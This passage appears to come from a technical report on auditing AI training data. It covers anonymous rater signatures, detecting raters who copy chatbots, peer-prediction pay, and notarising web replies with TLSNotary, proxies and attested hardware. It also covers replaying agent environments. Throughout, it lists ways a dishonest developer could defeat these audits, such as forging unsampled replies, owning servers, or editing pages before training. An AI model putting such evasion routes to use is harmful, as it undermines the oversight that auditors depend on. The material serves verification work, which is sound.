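The issuer can make mistakes or give credentials to people who don't exist. If the project accepts several issuers, one person may collect a credential from each. Requiring a credential also excludes honest raters who lack the documents to get one. The hardest problem to solve is that holders can rent out their credentials. At a hypothetical price of 20 dollars each, a developer could rent 500 for 10,000 dollars, which is 2% of the half-million-dollar labelling contract that Lambert treats as one of the smaller ones. Requiring credentials therefore makes fake raters cost money, but it does not show that the credential holders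 read any of the answers.

### Checking signatures without naming the raters

Raters may not want a regulator, a rival company or the public to know who judged which answers. The developer can keep them anonymous by moving the signature check into the zero-knowledge proof. When raters enrol, an independent registrar puts each pseudonym $p$ and public key $vk$ on a list and publishes the root $R$ of a Merkle tree over it. For a committed label record $r$, the developer proves that there are a key $vk$, a pseudonym $p$ and a signature $\sigma$ such that

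$$\mathrm{Verify}(vk, r, \sigma) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad (p, vk) \text{ is on the list with root } R.$$

With 1,000 raters, checking the second condition takes about ten hash computations per label. The auditor learns that some enrolled rater signed the label, but nothing about which one. The proof must also take the reward from the same record $r$. Otherwise, the developer could prove facts about genuine labels but train on different ones.

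If the developer hides everything about the raters, an auditor cannot make some checks, such as whether one key signed 30,000 labels in a day. Revealing the raters' pseudonyms lets the auditor group labels by rater, but hundreds of timed choices on medical or political questions might still identify a person. As a compromise, the developer can keep the pseudonyms hidden and prove chosen statistics, such as that at least 400 different keys signed labels and that none signed more than 5,000.

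Anonymity hinders an auditor most when they want to contact raters, because they have only pseudonyms. The rating company could forward messages, but it could also have its own staff answer them. A signature would show that a reply came from someone who holds the rater's key, but a developer that invented the rater would hold that key. The registrar could store raters' contact details in encrypted form and decrypt those of a few raters whom the auditor picks at random. Raters would have to agree to this when they enrol and trust the registrar with their names.

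### Raters who consult a language model

A real person with one account and a securely held key can still paste both answers into a chatbot and submit the chatbot's choice as their own, and the label will carry a valid signature.

In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33 to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used language models for a summarising task, as Xu and Malkin (2026) recount in *A Penny for Your Prompts*. Because text for summarising is easy to paste into a model, Xu and Malkin instead surveyed 250 people about privacy and drones in July and August 2025. They logged keystrokes, tab switches and pasted text, and counted anyone who seemed to have used a model for at least one written answer. The share was under 10% on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk, although every participant had an approval rate above 98%. These shares are estimates based on suspicious behaviour,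 because Xu and Malkin could not independently confirm who had used a model.

In the largest study so far, *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) matched the donated ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with 712,930 of the workers' submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. About 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on a submission at least once, but only 1% of submissions involved it, with no detectable rise over time. Just 21 workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. A language model classified the exchanges, and its labels agreed well, though not perfectly, with human judgements on a test set of 100 submissions.

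The 1% is an average over all kinds of studies. Assistance was more common in longer and better-paid tasks, which may be closer to professional labelling. All 408 workers used ChatGPT every week, which could make the estimate too high for Prolific as a whole. But about three quarters of them also regularly used other AI services, and Sehgal and colleagues did not see those histories, so the estimate could also miss some assistance.

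For preference labels, the more worrying results concern detection. Around half of the AI-assisted submissions included choices, ratings or exact answers, but Prolific's optional detector screens only written responses. Clients paid for 99.6% of the assisted submissions, including all 60 that had a payment decision and came from studies whose visible instructions prohibited AI.

*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowd workers. Forty-four of the 100 had noticed language-model use, and the most common clues were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast completion, each named by 28 of them. A preference label contains no prose, so only the second clue is available, and a rater who uses a model can avoid it by waiting before answering.

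Attention checks catch careless raters. *Users as Annotators (2025)* proposes pairing answers from two models, one known to be better, and estimating raters' reliability from their choices. This should expose people who choose at random. *Who is the Pronoun Pro? (2026)* had to disregard 23 of its 41 crowd workers for inattentive or otherwise poor work. However, a rater who copies a good model's choices would probably pass.

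Some projects let human raters use outside help. Annotators for *Skywork-Reward-V2 (2025)*, a project to build reward models from preference data, could consult search engines and leading language models while verifying preferences, and the project ran some comparisons through models in advance to save time. The label "human-verified" is accurate for such data, but an auditor could wrongly take it to mean that the raters worked unaided. The signed instructions should therefore state which tools raters may use.

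### A statistical test for copied labels

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, look for something in the raters' choices that a model's labels do not contain. The auditor first has a model label the same comparisons. Using only comparisons to which the model gave the same label, the auditor then scores each rater by

$$P(\text{agrees with a peer on the same question}) - P(\text{agrees with a peer across two different questions}).$$

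Suppose that, on comparisons where the model chose answer A, two honest raters both choose A 60% of the time, both choose B 20% of the time and disagree on the rest. They agree on the same question 80% of the time. Each chooses A 70% of the time overall, so their choices on two unrelated questions match with probability $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$. The score is the difference between these two rates, 0.22. A rater who copies the model always chooses A on these comparisons, so they match an honest peer 70% of the time whether or not the questions are the same, and their score is zero.

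Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 10,461 comparisons of chatbot answers, replacing some of the raters with simulated cheaters. The cheaters copied GPT-4, chose at random or nearly always gave the most common label. On average, a randomly chosen original rater outscored a randomly chosen cheater with probability 0.85, compared with 0.65 to 0.70 for four other methods. That is good enough to decide whom to investigate but not to accuse anyone. Some of the original raters may also have been cheating.

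The test works best when the auditor uses the same model as the cheaters. If the models differ, copied labels can still correlate with human ones in ways the auditor's model does not account for. Zhang and colleagues also find that the test may fail against raters who form their own opinion and then blend it with the model's. The five models they tried were all from GPT-4's generation or smaller, and a newer model might imitate human choices more closely.

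The method was designed to catch lazy workers, and a dishonest developer could defeat it fairly easily. The developer could invent several raters and make them all depart from the model's choice on the same arbitrary questions. These raters would then score well because they would agree with one another more than the model's choices would explain.

### Instructions, layouts and bribes

A signature can only help show that a label is authentic, meaning that the signer made the recorded choice when shown the recorded responses. An authentic label can still be insincere if the choice doesn't reflect what the signer thinks under the stated instructions.

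Instructions can bias the ratings of honest raters. If the guidelines tell raters to prefer confident answers, they may honestly choose the reckless answer about the medicines. The auditor can use the signed hash to confirm that the guidelines they receive are the ones in the record, then read them for such rules. But a manager can give further instructions by telephone, which no hash covers. Former raters are the most likely source of information about those instructions.

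Layout is harder to judge. Lambert calls interface design "more of an art than a science" and notes that few people have studied how small changes affect users. He lists several known biases among raters, who can be swayed by an answer's beginning, length and formatting. A developer could exploit these biases by showing the favoured answer in bullet points and hiding part of the other behind a "read more" button. An auditor who has the signed layout can display the page as the rater saw it.

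An auditor can check whether position influenced the raters by counting how often the first response wins. If the app randomises the order of each pair and position has no effect, the first response wins about half the time. Over 10,000 comparisons, chance alone would rarely move that share outside 49 to 51%, so 53% under random ordering would show that position influenced the raters. The auditor also needs the random seed to confirm that the order was random, because a developer that always puts its favoured answer first can attribute its high share of wins to quality.

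Bribery leaves less evidence, because a rater who accepts money to favour one kind of answer still signs an authentic record with no false fields. Payment records or a whistleblower could expose the bribery, as could independent raters who disagree with the bribed ones on the same comparisons. Bribes can also look like ordinary quality control. For example, a developer could plant test questions, choose the answers itself, and pay a bonus to raters who match them. Raters would soon learn what the developer wants and may apply it to every question. The signed instructions should therefore also include the payment rule.

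### Raters who misreport to influence the model

Raters may also label dishonestly to change how the finished model behaves. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study this problem in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They call a training method strategyproof if no rater can gain by labeling dishonestly, whatever the others report.

In their example, each response has two features, called directness and caution here. The first rater values only directness and the second only caution, so their true weights are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. The model can learn response $a$, with features $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, or response $b$, with features $(\tfrac34, 0)$. A rater's satisfaction is the sum of each feature multiplied by the rater's weight for it. Response $a$ gives each rater $\tfrac12$, while $b$ gives the first $\tfrac34$ and the second nothing. A method that maximises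 average satisfaction therefore chooses $a$.

Now the first rater pretends to dislike caution and labels as if their weights were $(1, -1)$. Their apparent satisfaction with $a$ falls to zero, so the total for $a$ drops from 1 to $\tfrac12$. The total for $b$ stays at $\tfrac34$, so the method switches to $b$. The first rater's true satisfaction rises from $\tfrac12$ to $\tfrac34$ and the second rater's falls from $\tfrac12$ to zero, even though every label carries a valid signature from the rater who gave it.

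Kleine Buening and colleagues show that two published methods are vulnerable to strategic raters. Pessimistic Social Welfare maximises a cautious estimate of average satisfaction, and a single strategic rater can make its result almost arbitrarily bad. A nearly identical example shows the same weakness in MaxMin-RLHF, which maximises the satisfaction of the least satisfied rater. They also cite earlier work showing that standard training on pooled labels amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that scores options by their positions in voters' rankings and gives voters reasons to misreport their preferences.

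Removing raters' incentive to misreport their preferences limits how well a method can satisfy them. A classic theorem on voting shows that any strategyproof method must in effect obey one rater, restrict itself to a fixed pair of options, or choose randomly between rules of these kinds. With $k$ raters, such a method achieves in the worst case at most $1/k$ of the best possible average satisfaction, or a tenth for ten raters.

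Their remedy accepts a small incentive to lie. It estimates each rater's weights separately, takes the median for each feature, and trains the model to do well even under the least favourable estimates consistent with the data. Exaggerating does not help a rater much, because moving an extreme value further out leaves the median where it is. With $d$ features and $n$ comparisons per rater, the most that a rater can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$. The loss in average satisfaction is at most of the order of

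$$\sqrt{d/k} + k\sqrt{d/n},$$

leaving out logarithms and a factor for how well the comparisons cover the options. Doubling the number of raters reduces the first term but doubles the second, unless each rater also makes four times as many comparisons.

The guarantee assumes that satisfaction is a weighted sum of known features and that the model can adjust each feature independently. Neither assumption is obviously true of a chatbot, where more caution often means less directness. Using the median also relies on each rater having only one account. If one person runs eleven accounts on a project with ten honest raters, that person controls every median. Raters can use pseudonyms, but the developer must be able to tell which labels came from the same rater.

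### Paying raters for truthful answers

Peer prediction tries to make honesty profitable by basing a rater's pay on how their answers relate to other raters' answers, with no need for a known correct one. Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, designed such a payment for comparisons. Rater 1 compares the cautious answer with the reckless one, rater 2 compares a vague answer with the reckless one, and rater 3 compares the same vague answer with the cautious one. Write $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$ for their reports, each $+1$ if the rater prefers the first answer named and $-1$ otherwise. Rater 1 receives

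$$s_1 s_2 - s_1 s_3.$$

If rater 1 really prefers the cautious answer, they should expect the vague one to do better against the reckless answer than against the cautious one. Say they expect the vague answer to beat the reckless one with probability 70% and the cautious one with probability 30%. An honest report then earns 0.8 on average, and a false one loses 0.8. Losses can be deducted from a fixed wage.

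Chen, Feng and Yu prove that if the other raters are honest, each rater does best by being honest too. When all raters use the same strategy, none pays more than honesty, but one other strategy, reporting the opposite of what they think, pays the same. They also tested the payments on real data about sushi preferences and musical taste, and honest reports still earned more than false ones even though the data did not fully satisfy the theory's assumptions.

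A labelling project can meet some of those assumptions. Three-way comparisons are easy to arrange because the model produces several answers to each prompt. Preferences also have to be roughly transitive, and raters must start with the same beliefs about how others will choose. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision (2026)*, which applies peer prediction to evaluating language models, calls the shared-beliefs assumption the biggest barrier to practical use and proves that a large and diverse pool of participants can remove the need for it. The theory also assumes that raters want only to maximise their average pay. A rater who wants to change the model, or who accepts a bribe, will weigh the bonus against what they gain by lying.

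A further difficulty is that a company may pay a bonus only above a certain score or dismiss the lowest scorers. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, found that without strong assumptions, no existing scoring method kept honesty the best policy for every payment rule that increases with the score. They propose one that does for questions with two possible answers. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, extend this kind of guarantee to rankings by paying raters according to how many pairs of answers they put in the same order as a randomly chosen peer. Their evidence comes from simulated rankings and the sushi data, and they have not reported a trial with paid raters of chatbot answers.

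All these payments rely on an operator who wants honest labels. A dishonest developer could invent the peers or tell raters in advance which answers will earn a bonus. For the scheme to count as evidence, an independent party would have to assign the comparisons, keep raters from coordinating and calculate the payments from the signed labels.

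## Establishing what websites and outside services returned

Unlike a rater, who can sign a judgement, an ordinary website does not sign the pages it sends. Suppose the model in training looks up two medicines in a commercial online database to answer a question about them. The database returns "serious interaction", but the developer stores "no known interaction". The developer's own log of the encrypted session cannot expose this, because the developer can rewrite the log so that every cryptographic check in it still passes.

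### Why an encrypted session convinces only the client

TLS, the protocol behind "https" addresses, has two phases. In the handshake, the server presents a certificate that ties its public key to its domain name, and it signs its part of a key exchange. The client and server then derive the same session keys. In the record phase, they use these keys to encrypt each message and compute its authentication tag, a checksum that nobody can produce without the key.

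The client trusts a reply with a correct tag because only it and the server hold the key, and the client knows it did not write the reply itself. An auditor doesn't know whether the developer, which is the client here, wrote the reply. The developer can encrypt "no known interaction" with the shared key and compute a valid tag for it. The server's signature doesn't rule this out, because it covers only the key exchange and not the messages that follow.

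TLSNotary's *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (2026) compares such a transcript to a screenshot. Someone else has to take part while the session is running, because cryptography applied afterward cannot add a witness.

### Splitting the client's key

TLSNotary, an open-source protocol, began in 2013 as an idea for settling disputes over bitcoin purchases by having the buyer prove that a bank transfer had gone through. The first version stopped working when websites moved to TLS 1.2. *DECO* (Zhang, Maram and colleagues, 2019) presented a protocol for newer versions of TLS, and a team began rebuilding TLSNotary in 2022. In both systems, a second party, here called the notary, holds part of the client's key. The server needs no changes, and the two parties appear to it as a single client.

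Small numbers show how the split works. Everyone computes powers of 5 and keeps only the remainder after division by 23. (Real sessions typically use elliptic curves, on which nobody can feasibly work backwards to the exponents.) The server picks the secret exponent 6 and sends $5^6$, which leaves 8. The developer picks 4 and the notary picks 3, and together they send the server $5^4 \cdot 5^3 = 5^7$, which leaves 17. The server raises 17 to the sixth power and gets 12. On the client's side,

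$$8^4 \cdot 8^3 \equiv 2 \cdot 6 \equiv 12 \pmod{23}.$$

The developer knows the 2, the notary knows the 6, and only the server knows the 12. The developer and the notary then use multiparty computation, which lets them compute a joint result without revealing their inputs to each other. They derive the session keys in two shares, each useless alone, and encrypt the request together.

When the encrypted reply arrives, the developer must commit to it before receiving the information needed to decrypt it. This prevents the developer from substituting a different reply once it can compute a valid tag for one. The notary signs a statement that the session took place, with commitments to the data exchanged, but never sees the contents. The developer can later reveal parts of the session, such as the database's answer, and keep others hidden, such as its own password.

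The notary must not collude with the developer, because together they hold the whole key and could invent a session. An auditor can rule this out by acting as the notary, but anyone who checks the evidence later has to trust whoever was the notary. TLSNotary suggests requiring statements from several independent notaries, but each would need a separate session. A live site may answer each session differently, while the model in training saw only one of the replies. Splitting the notary's role among several parties in one session would avoid this problem, but TLSNotary considers it not yet practical.

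### Proxies that record the traffic

TLSNotary's *Introducing Proxy Mode* (2026) describes an arrangement that uses fewer computing resources, in which the witness runs a proxy between the developer and the server. The proxy forwards the encrypted traffic and keeps a copy. The developer holds the complete session keys but cannot change the copy.

After the session, the developer proves in zero knowledge that the session keys follow from the master secret of this handshake, that the same keys decrypt the "Finished" messages at the end of the handshake, and that the tags on the recorded replies are correct under those keys. The contents of the "Finished" messages depend on the master secret and on everything sent before them. If the developer could choose the key freely, it could look for one that decrypts the recorded bytes into a more favorable reply.

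The proxy's operator must not collude with the developer, and the connection between the proxy and the server must be secure. According to TLSNotary, an attacker could undermine that security by tampering with the internet's address directory or its routing. Because the developer knows the session keys, it could insert false replies if it controlled part of this connection, and the proxy would record them as the server's. Many sites also block network addresses that belong to data centres, so a proxy hosted in one may be unable to reach them.

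*Deploying TLS Oracles Using Interactive ZK* (Xie, 2025) lists the same conditions for the two methods and adds that both require trusting the server. Xie, whose company Primus Labs sells such systems, recommends running the witness's software in attested hardware to reduce the risk of collusion.

### Attested hardware and servers that sign

A proxy inside attested hardware needs no zero-knowledge proofs, because the program in the protected part of the processor opens the connection to the server, reads the reply in plain text and signs it. TLSNotary's *Where does your trust live?* (2026) reports that Peer, a payment service, moved its checks to such hardware in Amazon's cloud and cut the time they took from about thirty seconds to under one. TLSNotary, which offers a competing method and says it is not neutral, concedes that Peer's signatures became harder to forge.

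With this method, the developer must not collude with the hardware vendor, because whoever holds the vendor's signing keys can produce false attestations that look valid. The developer also must not have physical access to the machine. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that one physical attack, TEE.fail, takes 1,000 dollars and 15 minutes. A developer that runs the hardware in its own data centre has the access needed for such an attack, so the machine should be kept somewhere else.

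The attestation identifies the program only by a hash. To learn what the program does, the auditor has to read the source code, rebuild the program and compare hashes. The program also has access to the developer's passwords and prompts. TLSNotary's alternative is to put the notary's software in the hardware, where it handles only encrypted data.

The database could make all of this unnecessary by signing each reply together with the request and the time. It would then be a signed oracle, and an auditor could check a reply years later without trusting a notary. Zhang and colleagues object that websites would have to change their software and could choose which data to sign. These objections are weaker for a paid data service, because an auditor could require the developer to buy only from services that sign. The auditor would still have to trust the service not to collude with the developer.

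### Measurements on AI agents

*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, December 2025) applied web proofs to AI agents. The adversary in the paper is the host that runs an agent and can alter its inputs, outputs and tool results. A developer can alter the same things in its own rollouts.

In VET, a public identity document lists the agent's model, its tools, and how to check each one, for example with a notary's public key. The model and each tool can use a different kind of proof, and the auditor accepts an output only if every proof is valid and the steps fit together. For each web service, the document also gives the hashes of two small programs. One turns the model's tool call into a web request, and the other extracts from the reply the text the model will read. The auditor reruns both, because otherwise the developer could present a genuine web proof that the service returned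 "serious interaction" but show the model something else.

Grigor and colleagues timed calls to five commercial models, using TLSNotary for the notarised calls. Prompts were 500 bytes and replies 1 kilobyte, in sessions of up to 32 messages.

| Model called | Direct | Attested proxy | Notarised, 1st message | Notarised, 32nd message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.18 s | 2.29 s | 3.30 s | 7.30 s |
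| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 s | 1.97 s | 2.46 s | 6.61 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 s | 4.68 s | 5.34 s | 8.86 s |
| Mistral 3B | 0.75 s | 0.76 s | 1.33 s | 5.94 s |
| Mistral 8B | 0.90 s | 1.06 s | 1.59 s | 6.03 s |

They report that a notarised call typically takes less than three times as long as a direct one. This is about right as an average, since a message in a 32-message session with Claude Haiku 4.5 took 4.2 seconds with a software notary, 2.3 times as long as a direct call. By the 32nd message, however, notarised calls took more than three times as long as direct ones for four of the five models, and nearly eight times as long for the fastest model. The time grows because every request to a chat model resends the whole conversation. A database lookup doesn't do that, so the first-message column is probably a better guide to most tool calls in training.

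These figures already include an optimisation, in which Grigor and colleagues opened a new TLSNotary session for each message while the previous one was still running. A single long session is slow to open because set-up time grows with the amount of data the session can carry, and in the tests it ran out of capacity after six messages. Running the notary in attested hardware lengthened a 32-message exchange from 136 to 152 seconds. Size limits may matter more than speed. The public notary accepted 4 kilobytes of requests and 16 kilobytes of replies per session, and the researchers' own notaries accepted 64 kilobytes each way, which is smaller than many web pages.

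In a case study, a trading agent fetched public market data through an attested proxy and notarised its calls to Claude Haiku 4.5, which carry confidential prompts and passwords. A decision took 5.8 seconds with notarised calls and 4.2 seconds when the attested proxy handled those calls too.

VET assumes that every outside service behaves as specified and does not collude with the host. These assumptions are reasonable when the agent calls a well-known provider that has no stake in the trades. They are much less safe for reward data, because the developer chooses the services and may own some of them.

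The system also doesn't prevent replay of old proofs. A developer could reuse a reply that the database gave before it added a warning about the two medicines. Grigor and colleagues suggest adding timestamps or public random values that nobody could have known earlier. They also acknowledge that a host can show only the results it likes, and a developer can likewise leave out unfavourable transcripts even if it proves the others are genuine.

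### Proving the model's part as well

*zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) combines the model and its tools in a single proof, which is meant to catch a provider that swaps the advertised model for another or fabricates tool results. The proof covers the model's computation over the whole transcript and links each tool result to its own smaller proof. This is a web proof if the tool is a web service. If the tool is a local program, the smaller proof comes from a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which proves that an ordinary program ran correctly on given inputs.

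The system can therefore verify the output of a calculator, or of a test suite whose code and inputs are fixed. It can also show that a reply came from a particular server, but not that the reply is true. If a person or a laboratory produces the result and a server passes it on, the proof covers only that last step. Proving which server sent a reply also still requires a witness during the session, with the same condition against collusion.

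Proving a 512-token transcript from GPT-2, a small model from 2019, takes 0.40 seconds per token, which Wang and colleagues report is 767 times faster than the previous best system. Each token's computation depends only on earlier tokens, so the system gains its speed by covering every step in a single pass over the finished transcript. At this rate, proving a million such transcripts would take about six and a half years, unless the developer ran many machines in parallel. A real run of a coding assistant took 99.74 seconds to prove and 0.28 seconds to check.

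### Which sites TLSNotary can reach

A notary can witness only services that support a version of TLS it works with. TLSNotary works with TLS 1.2, and its proxy mode also relies on that version's method for deriving keys. *TLSNotary*, the roadmap from PSE, the research group behind the project, listed full support for TLS 1.3 as paused in May 2026 and a production-ready version 1.0 as planned for the second half of the year. TLSNotary has since announced its first beta release.

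Many websites can still be reached through the older version, TLS 1.2. *Thou Shall Not Pass* (2026) cites a survey in which 75.3% of websites supported TLS 1.3, fewer than supported TLS 1.2. But a service that accepts only TLS 1.3 cannot be reached this way, and a developer with something to hide could prefer such services for that reason.

Zhang and colleagues say that DECO works with both versions of TLS, but Brave's *Commitments and zero-knowledge attestations over TLS 1.3* argues that neither DECO nor the other earlier protocols it lists explicitly offer secure support for TLS 1.3. Brave, which makes a web browser, presents its own protocol, DiStefano, as filling this gap.

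### The cost of twenty million transcripts

A training run with one million rollouts, each with 20 calls to outside services, produces 20 million transcripts. TLSNotary's *Proxy mode benchmarks* (2026) gives times for a 1-kilobyte request and a 2-kilobyte reply. With a split key, a session took between 3.6 seconds on a fibre connection and 14.5 seconds on cable, while the proxy mode took 1.0 to 1.6 seconds. If the sessions run one after another, the total times for all 20 million transcripts are as follows.

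| Method | All 20 million calls | Random 1% (200,000 calls) |
|---|---|---|
| Split key | 2.3 to 9.2 years | 8 to 34 days |
| Proxy | 231 to 370 days | 2.3 to 3.7 days |

A developer would run many sessions at once. With 1,000 in parallel at the fibre speed, the split-key method would finish all 20 million in 20 hours. But each session uploads about 30 megabytes of preparatory data, which adds up to 600 terabytes. Sending that in 20 hours would require a steady 67 gigabits per second. A 1% sample would reduce the upload to 6 terabytes, and the proxy mode does not need it at all.

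Longer replies take more time. In TLSNotary's tests, the proxy mode took 2.6 seconds for a 51-kilobyte reply, and the split-key method took about twice as long. Most of the extra time comes from keeping parts of the reply hidden. If the developer reveals everything, reply size has little effect on the time, according to TLSNotary (2025).

Notarising a sample of calls is useful only if the developer cannot predict which calls will be sampled. Otherwise, the developer could make those calls honestly and invent the replies to the rest. It could also reserve harmless tasks for the notarised calls, so that the sample would not be representative.

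With a split key, the auditor cannot fully hide which calls will be notarised, because the developer needs the notary from the start of the session. At best, the auditor can announce the choice after the model has written its request. The developer can still fabricate the other 99% of the replies, so the auditor has to compare them with the notarised ones. Suppose 30% of the notarised calls count as successes, with a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points. Turning 100,000 failures into successes among the other calls would raise their success rate by about half a point, which the auditor would probably notice. The auditor would not detect a thousand false replies, or any forgery that left the averages unchanged.

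A proxy allows a much better test, because the resource-intensive proof comes after the session. After the developer has sent all 20 million calls through the proxy and committed to every reply, the auditor picks 200,000 calls at random and asks for proofs. If $k$ replies are false, the probability that the sample misses them all is about $0.99^k$, which is 37% for 100 false replies and 0.004% for 1,000. The developer also cannot invent a call, because the proxy would have no matching traffic. TLSNotary's current software prepares part of the proof before each session, so it would need some changes to avoid all the proof work for unselected calls.

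### What a web proof establishes

A valid web proof establishes that a server with a certificate for a given domain name sent these bytes in this session, if the witness was honest and the method's other conditions held. The bytes can still be misleading if the developer reveals only part of the reply. The database's page might list "serious interaction" for the two medicines in question and "no known interaction" for a different pair further down, and the developer could reveal only the second phrase. Zhang and colleagues call this quoting out of context, and they address it by proving where in the page's structure the revealed text appears. The auditor can also insist on seeing the whole reply.

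A developer can bypass a web proof by owning the server. It can register a domain with a medical-sounding name, get an ordinary certificate and serve whatever replies it wants the model to see. The proof is valid, and an honest notary would have no reason to reject it. An auditor can require a list of permitted domains before training starts and investigate who controls each one. Ownership through a subsidiary or a friendly supplier is harder to find, and a domain's owner may also let customers publish pages on that domain.

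A server can also recognise the developer by its account or network address and send it a page that nobody else gets, either by arrangement or because the developer changed a setting in its account. The auditor can check for this by requesting the same page from another address and account, although differences may have innocent causes such as location or a recent update. The proxy mode's drawback is useful here, because requests reach the server from the proxy's address instead of the developer's. The server could still identify the developer by an account name or an agreed phrase in the request.

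Comparing what different visitors see does not help if the developer changed the page before training. The developer could edit an article in a public encyclopedia to say that the two medicines are safe together, let the model look it up, and then restore the original text. The server would be working normally, every visitor would see the same false sentence, and the web proof would be correct. The article's edit history would show the change, though perhaps under an unfamiliar name. For sites that keep no history, the auditor would need archived copies from before and after the training run.

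The developer can also leave the reply unchanged but falsify the score. For example, the database might return "serious interaction", the model might tell the user that the medicines are safe, and the developer might still record a reward of 1. The web proof covers the reply but not the reward. If a fixed rule turns replies into rewards, the proof of training can apply that rule to the notarised bytes, so a false score violates one of the proof's equations. If a person or a reward model judges how well the model used the reply, the auditor needs separate evidence for that judgement.

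## Checking environments that the developer runs

Web proofs don't help when the developer runs the environment, because the developer controls both the replies and the logs. But unlike a rater or a live website, this environment is a program, so the developer can commit to its code before training and the auditor can later run the same code on the same inputs.

Such environments include code sandboxes (isolated machines that hold a software project and its tests), simulated applications and stored copies of real websites. Developers often package them for reuse. For example, *INTELLECT-3* (2025), the technical report on the model of the same name, describes environments as installable Python modules that include the tasks and the data needed for scoring. A developer can hash such a package and publish the hash.

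Suppose the developer in the medicine example replaces the live database with a stored copy. The model looks up two medicines and reports whether they are safe to take together. A scoring program compares the model's answer with the entry in the copy and returns a reward of 1 or 0.

### The replay procedure

Before training, the developer commits to the program image, which contains the operating system, the libraries, the application and the scoring code. It also commits to each task's starting state and random seeds. The replay protocol for tool-using agents in *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) also fixes the tool definitions, the program that parses the model's output, and the rule for ending an episode.

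During training, the environment logs every action, observation and reward in order. *Davinci-Tool* (2026) also records the state before the first action and after the last. *AgentRewind* (2026) writes one record for each model or tool call, including the version of the files before and after the call, so a checker can restore the files at any step.

Once the developer has committed to the logs, the auditor picks episodes at random, in a number that depends on how rare a forgery they want to catch. For each episode, the auditor loads the image, restores the starting state and feeds in the recorded actions. The model isn't needed, because the log already contains what it did. If $E$ is the environment program and $k$ the seed, every step must satisfy

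$$(s_{t+1},\, o_t,\, r_t) = E(s_t, a_t; k),$$

where $s_t$ is the state, $a_t$ the recorded action, $o_t$ the observation and $r_t$ the reward. If the developer changed a reward from 0 to 1, the scoring program returns 0 and the record fails. Changing "serious interaction" to "no known interaction" in the log fails too, because the committed copy contains the original entry.

The equation does not show where the actions came from. A developer could write the actions by hand, run them through the environment and log the genuine replies, and every step would replay correctly. To catch this, the auditor must also check that the model produced those actions from its weights and random seed, as in the reinforcement learning sketch by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues.

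### A replay test on two small simulations

Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, tested exact replay on two standard control problems. In CartPole, a network moves a cart to keep a pole upright, and in Acrobot it swings up a two-part arm. Liu trained small networks from eight random seeds on each problem. A logger added every environment step and every weight update to a hash chain,

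$$h_t = H(h_{t-1} \,\|\, \text{record}_t),$$

where $H$ is SHA-256 and $\|$ means joining two strings. Changing one record changes every hash after it.

A verifier then reran the recorded steps from their seeds and required the states, rewards and end-of-episode flags to match exactly, as 32-bit numbers. All 1,122,403 comparisons in CartPole and all 1,742,570 in Acrobot matched. Liu also changed one reward in a copy of a CartPole log without recomputing the chain, and the verifier rejected the copy at the first record. But a dishonest developer would recompute the chain, so the chain only helps if someone else already holds its latest hash.

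Liu states that passing all these checks does not show that the logger was honest during training, or that the claimed training procedure produced the log. The paper's title refers to a wider point, that passing one kind of audit is weak evidence about the result of another. For example, Liu extracted largely overlapping rules from two networks, but the networks chose the same action in only 51.4% of new situations, about the rate expected by chance.

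Liu did not test replay on different hardware, and an auditor will rarely have the developer's exact machines. An early version of the log hashed a label that had no effect on training, so identical runs produced different hashes. The auditor and the developer therefore need to agree in advance on which fields to hash.

### What breaks exact replay

CartPole has no clock, network connection or competing programs, but a code sandbox may have all three. In *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) train coding agents by returning a sandbox to an earlier step and trying a different action, which requires restoring the sandbox reliably. They selected 3,472 tasks with a filter based on three reruns, and acknowledge that some nondeterminism remains. Three reruns mostly remove the worst cases, because a test that fails at random 10% of the time still gives the same result all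 three times with probability $0.9^3 + 0.1^3$, or 73%.

Programs that read the clock or create random identifiers produce different output each time. The system in *The Log is the Agent* (2026) takes timestamps from the recorded events and identifiers from a repeatable generator. Code that gets these values any other way works normally at first but causes a mismatch at replay. *MintAct* (2026) strips timestamps and session identifiers so that stored web pages replay consistently, and *Davinci-Tool* leaves such values out of comparisons if they do not affect the task. The auditor has to approve the list of ignored fields, because a developer could otherwise add one that matters, such as the date of a drug warning.

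Time limits cause a less obvious problem, because a busy server can cut an episode short and change its reward. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trains teams of up to nine agents against a deadline, and calculates elapsed time from a fixed model of how fast the agents run so that unrelated server load does not affect the result.

When several agents share files, the result can depend on which one writes first, so the log must record the order of events across all agents and the replay must follow that order. Zarov and colleagues fixed 24 environments in which agents interfered with one another's files, counters or graders. Their fixes included giving agents access one at a time. Races between threads inside a program are harder to log, so the developer may have to run the program on a single thread or drop the task.

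For network calls, the developer can store each reply and feed it back during replay. The recorded actions produce the same requests, so the stored replies are enough to rerun the environment. The developer still needs separate evidence that the replies are genuine, such as a web proof.

Language-model graders are the hardest to replay. Zarov and colleagues use GLM-5.2 to grade tasks with a written rubric. A model can grade the same answer differently on a second run because it samples its output at random and small rounding differences can change a token. *The Log is the Agent* stores the model's reply and reuses it. This makes the run repeatable, but the auditor must then trust the grade the developer recorded.

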